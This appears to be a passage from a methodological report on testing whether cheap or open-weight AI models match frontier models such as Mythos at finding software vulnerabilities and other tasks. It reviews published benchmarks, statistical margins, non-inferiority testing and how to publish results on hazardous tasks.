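The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in up to 66 of 80 when given only the function. If we also count runs in which a model mentioned the right function only after reporting something else, the whole-file total rises to 21, still far below the total for isolated functions.

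The DeepSeek figures are uncertain because Semgrep's run-by-run results don't match its summary, which lists no successes for the model on the FreeBSD function. In at least one OpenBSD run, DeepSeek described the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

Semgrep's main conclusion was that none of the models find these flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That holds only if giving a model the relevant function counts as such a hint, because all three frontier models recognized the FreeBSD flaw once they had the function. The experiment also doesn't show that small models are worse than frontier models, because both did badly on whole files. Semgrep didn't test Mythos.

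In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) at University College London ran a stricter test. They used six flaws linked to Mythos and gave each model the file containing the flaw, tools for reading the code and three attempts per flaw, but no hints. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but its listed identifier belongs to Claude Opus 4, a much older model.

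Kimi K2's result depended heavily on the setup. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Fort's repeat runs, but when given the whole file, it proposed other flaws in the same code instead. All 18 of its attempts cost $3.50, compared with about $61 for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 could have made about 17 times as many attempts for the same money, and nobody has checked whether that would have closed the gap.

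*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, reports a more favourable result for small models. It tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found, giving them the file that contained each flaw without saying what to look for. GPT-5.5 and a version of the open-weight Gemma 4 each found four. But Gemma got extra attempts when its server crashed, and most models had only one run per flaw. If two models get different results on 20% of tasks, nine tasks can support a margin no tighter than about 37 percentage points. The post describes its data as sparse and "not proof of anything".

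These tests still gave the models the right file. Fort had argued that a good system would narrow the search further by itself, and Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* provides some evidence for this. Vidoc, another security vendor, had each model split a file into chunks, then assigned a separate agent to each chunk. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, and Vidoc did not tell the model which one contained the vulnerability.

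| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Partial | Partial |

Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split of 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 8 would occur less than 1% of the time. The prompts and grading also differed, but the result suggests that automatic chunking can replace much of the manual help in Fort's tests.

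Both of Vidoc's models were frontier models when Mythos came out, so the study provides no evidence about small models. Vidoc also didn't report how many false alarms came from the other chunks, which matters because an agent that examines 42 chunks has 42 chances to raise a false alarm.

### AISLE's own scanner

Within a week, AISLE answered the objection about isolated code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings over several rounds. It can search the rest of the code for particular terms, but it can't run anything.

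Fort tested the scanner on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Three of the models had also taken the earlier test with the isolated function. The table shows how often each was right in three runs.

| Model | Function, vulnerable | Function, repaired | File, vulnerable | File, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
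| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The three models were right in 14 of 18 runs each time, but with the scanner they missed more real flaws and raised fewer false alarms. Keeping the same overall accuracy on much longer code, without hints, is an improvement. However, the test of the repaired file was lenient because it checked only whether the model still reported this flaw and ignored other false alarms in the file.

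AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. AISLE used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer had confirmed one by the time of the article, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw. All of AISLE's model calls that weekend cost less than $100.

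This is much better evidence than the April 7 tests, because nobody had told the model where to look and the bugs were new. But Fort doesn't name the coding assistants. If they ran on frontier models, small models did the searching but not the final sorting. The article also reports no attempt to find the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two original cases.

In an independent test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both missed the flaw on the first full scan. When clearbluejar repeated the scan on that file alone, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeats. Judged on the first scan alone, both models would have seemed unable to find it.

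False alarms were a more persistent problem. clearbluejar checked all 30 findings from Gemma's full scan by hand. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw he was looking for. At the earlier hypothetical price of $100 per expert check, reviewing the findings would cost $3,000, while all of the model calls in the project cost about $12.

clearbluejar then added a stage that asks whether an attacker could actually reach each flaw. It cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5, and it kept the known flaw in all five trials when he fed it in separately. He designed the stage after seeing these false alarms, however, so it needs a test on new code. He also doesn't say whether the one real defect survived.

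In July, AISLE tested a similar scanner on far more flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 publicly disclosed flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight projects. The researchers had each of ten cheap models scan the relevant files four times per flaw. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, found 65 of the 95, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. The scanner reported three or four distinct problems for every known flaw it rediscovered, though some of the others may also be real.

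The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Small models may therefore be much closer to frontier models on web applications than on operating systems, but Simecek and colleagues didn't test this because they used no frontier model to look for flaws. They all had ties to AISLE and acknowledge that they built the benchmark from the company's own discoveries. A scanner that works like AISLE's may therefore have an advantage on it, just as Mythos did on Fort's original two flaws.

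A comparison with Mythos on 95 tasks could support a margin of about 11 percentage points if the two models' results differed on 20% of the tasks. Running Mythos on HoF-Bench would be a useful next step, although its training data might have included some of the flaws.

### The case for comparing whole systems

Fort's best argument is that nobody looks for vulnerabilities with a model alone. Anthropic's system ranked files by how promising they looked, ran many copies of Mythos in parallel and filtered the results. If Anthropic's success depended partly on the software around Mythos, it makes sense to compare complete systems. A team can also run a cheap model on every file, but may only be able to afford to run an expensive one on some of them. Fort compares this to sending a hundred competent people instead of one genius to search a building for lost keys.

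APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) independently supports this view. It describes a researcher who built his own harness, replicated some of the Mythos findings and discovered new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* made the fullest version of the claim in June. He wrote that AISLE's system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws, but explicitly not at writing exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI found Mythos's lead clearest. He cited public records of CVEs, the identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. AISLE and Anthropic each had three in FreeBSD over the same period. In one OpenSSL release, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, which AISLE had also reported.

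These are real flaws that outside maintainers accepted, but the counts are too small to establish a match. Two systems with three discoveries each could still differ about sevenfold in how quickly they find flaws. The public record also doesn't show how much time or money either company spent, and Anthropic said it had many findings it couldn't yet disclose.

The results on curl are more impressive. In June, AISLE (2026) reported six new CVEs there, after Mythos had found one. On 24 August, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no findings. AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that curl's security team assigned CVEs to six of them within days, all rated low severity. The code was current, there were no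 known answers to memorize, and Stenberg had published the Mythos result before AISLE started.

The order of the scans still matters. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each of two systems can find 10, with five in common. Once developers fix the first system's discoveries, whichever system goes second will find five new flaws, and the first will find nothing more if it scans again. This can't fully explain the August result, because AISLE had also scanned curl before and developers had fixed what it found. But AISLE may have improved its system since then or spent more on the new scan.

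Fort doesn't say which models AISLE used on curl. In his June article, he says the company's system runs on widely available or open-source-derived models, which could include large ones. The curl results are good evidence that AISLE's system can find flaws that Mythos missed, but they don't show that small models can match Mythos. They also don't show that attackers could get the same results, since AISLE has published its simple scanner but sells access to its full system.

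The first comparison to include Mythos itself came in August. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 144 confirmed flaws that let users open other people's records, the same type of flaw as in its earlier test of GLM-5.2.

| Model | Share of flaws found | Share of findings that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not known |
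| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |

If the scores are independent, the 95% interval for GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos is about −6 to 10 points. GLM-5.2 would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin, but that margin is very loose when Mythos finds only 14% of the flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, led Mythos by about 21 points, far more than chance would explain.

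The harness probably affected these results as much as the models did. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, while the other models in the table used a standard prompt. Semgrep also scored Mythos by a different method. In its tests, changing only the harness changed the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found by a factor of 6.5. The comparison shows that a cheap model can beat one Mythos product at finding one type of flaw, but not whether it would still win if both used the same harness.

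### A comparison that would settle it

The most informative test would run Mythos and a named small model in both AISLE's harness and Anthropic's. This would show how much of any gap comes from the model and how much from the harness. All four combinations would scan the same current versions of several dozen projects at the same time, before anyone fixed any vulnerabilities, so that none could benefit from going later. The projects should include both operating systems written in C and web applications.

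Each combination would get the same total budget, including the cost of reviewing its findings. Fort estimates that GPT-OSS-120b costs about 1/600 as much per token as Mythos, so it could make many more passes over the code. But its reviewers would cost just as much, and a system that produced 30 findings for every real flaw would soon use up its budget. Reviewers shouldn't know which system produced a report, and they should judge both whether the flaw is real and how severe it is.

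Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain, so the margin would have to be a ratio of the two models' confirmed flaws. Suppose the small model must find at least 80% as many as Mythos. If the two are equally good and find no flaws in common, a test with 80% power needs about 250 confirmed flaws from each. If each model finds half of the other's flaws, about 125 from each would be enough. A looser requirement of 50% would need about 26 from each even without any overlap, though more if the flaws cluster in a few projects.

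AISLE had more than 280 CVEs across 78 projects by July, which suggests that totals of this size are achievable. It would be harder to get Anthropic to allow Mythos to run in somebody else's harness, and to find enough maintainers willing to read the reports.

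## Recurring faults in published claims, and what a sound report contains

Collecting several hundred confirmed flaws would take a lot of work, but many published claims of a match also lack things that take almost no effort to provide, such as a stated margin or a file showing the result on each task. Singh, whose planning tables appeared earlier, audited how people support the claim that compressing a model does not change its performance.

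### Sixteen claims about compressed models

Singh fixed the audit's rules and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts. The list covered a chosen set of research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documents, and included every statement that a compressed model performed as well as its original or negligibly worse. It contained 17 claims, one of which Singh later excluded because the recorded quotation was not in the source.

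| What the 16 remaining sources provided | Number |
|---|---|
| A margin set in advance | 0 |
| Results for each question on the tasks behind the claim | 0 |
| Results for each question, but only on other tasks | 3 |
| Too little usable information to assess the claim numerically | 5 |

Ten sources used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but always a measured result, such as the share of the original's score that the compressed model kept. A margin must be set before the test, so a result can't serve as one. Singh's audit at one point used each source's largest reported loss as its margin, which raised the number of claims with too few questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew that analysis and returned to a margin of 2 points for every claim.

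Four of the five claims that Singh could not assess omitted basic information, such as the number of questions or the original model's score, or gave their main evidence only as a chart image. The fifth concerned image captions, which are scored on a scale, while Singh's method needs answers that are either right or wrong.

By Singh's calculation, 10 of the other 11 claims used enough questions for a 2-point margin. The remaining one had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010. With the correction described earlier, it would need about 2,780, and some of the other 10 might fall short too. Even so, small tests were a less common fault than missing information. A developer can fix a small test by running more questions, but outsiders can't run the paired comparison without the results for each question.

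Singh does not call any of the claims false and thinks several are very probably correct. The sample was not meant to represent the whole field, and AI agents extracted the details, while one person resolved their disagreements. The audit covers only compressed models, so it can't show how often claims about dangerous capabilities have the same faults. The faults do occur there. For example, neither AISI's lag estimate nor the AISLE tests of April 2026 had a margin.

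### Tests that could not support the claim

In 2023, developers were training open models on answers from stronger proprietary models, such as ChatGPT, to imitate them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved a model's style and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid online raters had trouble seeing the difference, probably because a fluent answer looked as good to them as a correct one. Their ratings therefore lacked assay sensitivity for the skills that mattered.

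Imitation has since become much more effective. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested small models that had learned from larger models' written reasoning. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, while OpenThinker, a version of it trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, solved 31%. On the 2025 contest the scores were 7% and 26%. The 2023 study is therefore poor evidence that a cheap model trained on a stronger one's outputs must still be bad at hard tasks, but its warning about raters still applies.

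Developers have used the AIME to claim that small reasoning models match larger ones. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines a model's random choices, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points.

One of these models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 contest, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If a developer ran it ten times and published only the best score, that score would average about 36%, even though the model had not improved. Several groups had trained this model further and reported better results, but most of the gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs under identical conditions. Only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37%, showed a clear improvement across several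 tests.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model could match or beat a larger one with certain seeds. It also found that changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer on a multiple-choice science test moved most scores by more than 5 points. Some public testing tools always put the correct answer first.

Developers know about the problem. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says the 2025 AIME has so few questions that random variation makes accuracy comparisons "questionable". *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, still warns that a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise. It adds that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of two other model families.

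Averaging many runs removes the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. If each model gets one attempt per question, and one succeeds where the other fails on 20% of the questions, the tightest margin a 30-question test can support is about 20 points. Some hacking benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, are not much bigger.

Claims based on private benchmarks are hard to check. In July 2026, the cloud-hosting company Vercel announced, based on a private benchmark, that an open-weight model had frontier-level cyber capability. Keeping the benchmark private protects it from leaks, but readers can't tell which parts of hacking it covers or whether its tasks are hard enough to reveal a gap. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at hacking, although it had scored close to them on popular benchmarks (The Decoder,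 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). A company with a private test could let an independent evaluator run it, or at least publish a table of the skills it covers and the scores of several models known to differ in ability.

### A claimed gap needs the same proof

People can also claim a gap without adequate evidence. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot has not published the test behind its claim of reduced ability.

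Moonshot's claim of a reduction is reassuring, so the burden of proof should fall on Moonshot. It would have to reject the null hypothesis that the reduction is no larger than some margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model solves 40 of 70 hacking tasks and a new one solves 26. The older model solves 18 tasks that the new one fails, and the new one solves 4 that the older one fails. The reduction is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32. This is evidence of some reduction, but it doesn't establish that the reduction exceeds 10 points.

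To show a loss of ability, Moonshot would need tasks that the earlier model often solved. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, so a successor's failure to do so would not demonstrate any loss. A comparison with K3 could also miss the effect of removing the data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, a skill that also helps with hacking. Removing the data might have made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, yet still left it better than K3. Moonshot should also measure how much of the lost ability a modest amount of further training on hacking data restores.

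Claims of superiority in AI research often have similar weaknesses. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the higher-scoring model's lead was more than trivial compared with how much it varied between datasets, whether that model won on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether it would stay ahead if any fifth of them were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these checks. On the leaderboard that Oh studied most closely, rankings were least reliable among the top ten models, where people are most likely to announce a new leader.

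### A study that certified one match and declined another

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these faults in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They worked at Microsoft on software that turns written call-centre instructions, such as when to raise a customer's priority, into a workflow a computer can carry out. They wanted to know whether a cheaper model could replace one that reasons at length before answering.

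The cheaper model, GPT-5.3-chat, ran in a harness that selected relevant examples and assembled the final workflow, while the reference models received one large prompt. All the models attempted the same 635 rules, and the researchers set an equivalence margin of 5 points in advance. A positive difference in the table means the cheaper model did better.

| Cheaper model | Reference | Difference | 90% interval |
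|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the harness | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 points | −2.0 to 3.6 |
| GPT-5.3-chat with the harness | Opus 4.6 | −3.5 points | −6.4 to −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with its best setup | GPT-5.2 | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with its best setup | Opus 4.6 | −12.6 points | −15.9 to −9.3 |

The first row establishes equivalence. In the second row, McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.067), which many reports would have announced as a match. Iyer and colleagues instead called the result "near-parity" because the interval extends beyond 5 points, and said that equivalence held only at a margin of 7 points.

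GPT-4.1 served as a check on assay sensitivity. It failed both comparisons, which suggests that the test doesn't certify every cheap model. However, the third row doesn't quite rule out a match with GPT-5.2, because the interval includes a deficit of 4.9 points, just under the 5-point margin.

The certified match is also limited to a comparison of whole setups, because the cheaper model had the better harness. With similar help, Opus 4.6's best setup scored 88.8%, 8.2 points above the cheaper model's best. Iyer and colleagues report this gap in their summary. The result can help a company decide whether to replace its existing GPT-5.2 setup, since the cheaper setup reached the same quality with half the tokens, but it doesn't establish whether the models are equally capable.

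The study is unusually careful, but it has other weaknesses. The rules came from only seven families, and when the researchers allowed for this, the uncertainty in an individual score rose to 15 to 25 points either way. The equivalence tests paired the results rule by rule but do not appear to have made the same allowance, so their intervals may be too narrow. An AI judge graded the workflows, although it agreed with two authors on 91 of 100 samples. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from releasing the data.

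### The contents of a sound report

Medical journals have a checklist for such studies, the non-inferiority and equivalence extension of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) details the 2012 version. As *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* explains, under the extension investigators should report the margin and how they chose it, the sample size calculation, and whether the confidence interval was one-sided or two-sided. They should also explain how closely the patients, treatments and outcomes resemble those in the trials that showed the established drug to work. For an AI test, the equivalent is evidence that the tasks and harness can distinguish the reference model from weaker ones.

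A checklist doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of major medical journals, found that articles almost always stated the margin, but more than half didn't try to justify it, and some of the rest said only that it was "deemed appropriate". *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to register a trial in a public database before they will publish it, partly to stop selective reporting. An AI tester could similarly post the margin, list of stages and planned analysis before running the models.

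The voluntary draft guide described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results. It covers automated benchmarks, so a trial with human participants would need further guidance. Singh proposes a shorter standard for comparing any two similar models: declare a margin, run a paired test, report how often the models disagree, compare the number of questions with the number needed, and release the result for each question. For a dangerous capability, the report should also state the decision it will inform, what the tasks cover and how the testers elicited each model's best performance.

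The table fills in such a report for an invented study of an open-weight candidate and a restricted frontier model.

| Part of the report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Claim | At each of three essential stages of an attack on a company, the candidate falls short of the reference by less than 8 points |
| Decision | Whether to lift restrictions on the reference because attackers could use the candidate instead |
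| Margin and reason | 8 points, which preserves three-quarters of the reference's advantage over older open models (at least 32 points at every stage in a pilot) |
| Coverage | Web applications and office networks; no industrial equipment and no active defenders |
| Elicitation | A separate harness for each model, 40 hours of expert tuning on other tasks, up to $50 per task, safeguards off |
| Control | An older version of the reference trailed it by 14 points at finding flaws (95% interval 9 to 19) |
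| Analysis | Paired, with a 95% interval for each stage; one attempt per task |
| Data | The outcome of every task, without the text of the tasks |

If discordance is 20%, a test at one stage needs about 245 tasks for 80% power at the 2.5% error rate. To have an 80% chance of recognising a match at all three stages, the testers would need about 370 tasks per stage, assuming results are independent across stages. They wrote 400 tasks for each of the first two stages but could afford to build only 60 networks for the third.

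| Stage | Tasks | Only the reference solved | Only the candidate solved | Shortfall and 95% interval | Match within 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 400 | 42 | 34 | 2 points (−2 to 6) | Shown |
| Building working attacks | 400 | 90 | 22 | 17 points (12 to 22) | Ruled out |
| Taking over networks | 60 | 9 | 5 | 7 points (−5 to 19) | Undecided |

A match is shown when the whole interval for the shortfall lies below the margin, and ruled out when the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive if the control fails, however narrow the interval, because the test might have missed a real gap.

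The results of this study rule out the overall claim, because the candidate is clearly worse at building attacks, an essential stage. The interval for building attacks starts at 11 points even if the testers divide the error rate by three to correct for testing three stages. The results therefore don't support lifting the restrictions. The testers can still report that the candidate matches the reference at finding flaws, which would matter to companies deciding how soon to repair their software.

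Pooling all 860 tasks would have hidden these findings. The average shortfall is 9.3 points, with an interval from about 6 to 12.5. That interval includes the margin, so the average alone would have left the whole claim undecided.

A verdict applies only to the claim that was tested, so the report should repeat that claim beside it. The interval for building attacks rules out a match. If the claim had been that the candidate is behind by more than 8 points, the same interval would have supported it, whereas an undecided result supports neither claim.

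Honest testers should expect to report undecided results often. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 1,207 showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. An undecided report is still useful if it gives the tightest margin the data support and how many more tasks would be needed to reach a decision. In the meantime, the invented study's undecided result for taking over networks is a reason to keep the restrictions and for defenders to prepare.

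### Publishing results on hazardous tasks

Testers can't always publish their tasks, because a working attack on unpatched software could harm its users, and detailed answers about pathogens could help somebody make a weapon. But outsiders can check the main calculation without seeing the tasks. For each stage, they need only the number of tasks where both models succeeded, only the cheap model did, only the frontier model did, or neither did. These four counts are enough to recalculate a simple paired interval, and they reveal nothing about any individual task.

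A more useful file would have one row per task, with a random identifier, the stage, a rough difficulty level and the outcome of every attempt by each model. It should also use random labels to show which tasks share a program or network, so that readers can allow for related tasks. Such a file can reveal basic mistakes that can't be seen in the overall scores. For example, Singh found cases on a public leaderboard in which the original model and its compressed version had been scored on different questions.

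Outcomes alone don't show whether the grading was sound. Singh describes a model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%, on exactly the same outputs, when the software that extracted its final answers changed. Testers should therefore keep the full outputs and the grading code, and let a few trusted reviewers examine them. These reviewers could be government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, or independent evaluators with suitable security. They should be free to choose which tasks to inspect, because a developer could otherwise show them only the well-graded ones.

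Testers can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string calculated from its contents, to prove that the material has not changed since the test. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. Singh used hashes because copyright prevented the audit from republishing many of its sources. The release instead gives each source's address and version, a hash of every captured file and a script for retrieving the files. Hazardous tasks have no public address, so a reviewer would have to get the files from the testers and compare the hashes.

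A plain hash can reveal short or predictable text. If a task has a one-word answer, someone could hash every plausible word until one matched. Testers can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before hashing it and giving that string only to reviewers. They should publish the hashes before running the models, to show that they didn't replace inconvenient tasks after seeing the results.

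Even anonymous outcomes can help an attacker choose a model, because a detailed table might show that one free model is unusually good at a particular step in handling pathogens. For the most dangerous categories, testers could combine several kinds of task in the public file, or publish only the verdict and give the counts to governments and reviewers. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers, so the report should name them and state what they checked.

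Some tasks need to be withheld only temporarily. Testers can publish software flaws once developers have fixed them and most users have installed the updates. This can happen within months, so testers should set a date for reviewing each withheld task. Biological knowledge doesn't become outdated in this way, so they may have to withhold those tasks indefinitely. They could still publish harmless examples of the same format and difficulty, with the models' full answers and grades, so that readers can see what the test demanded.
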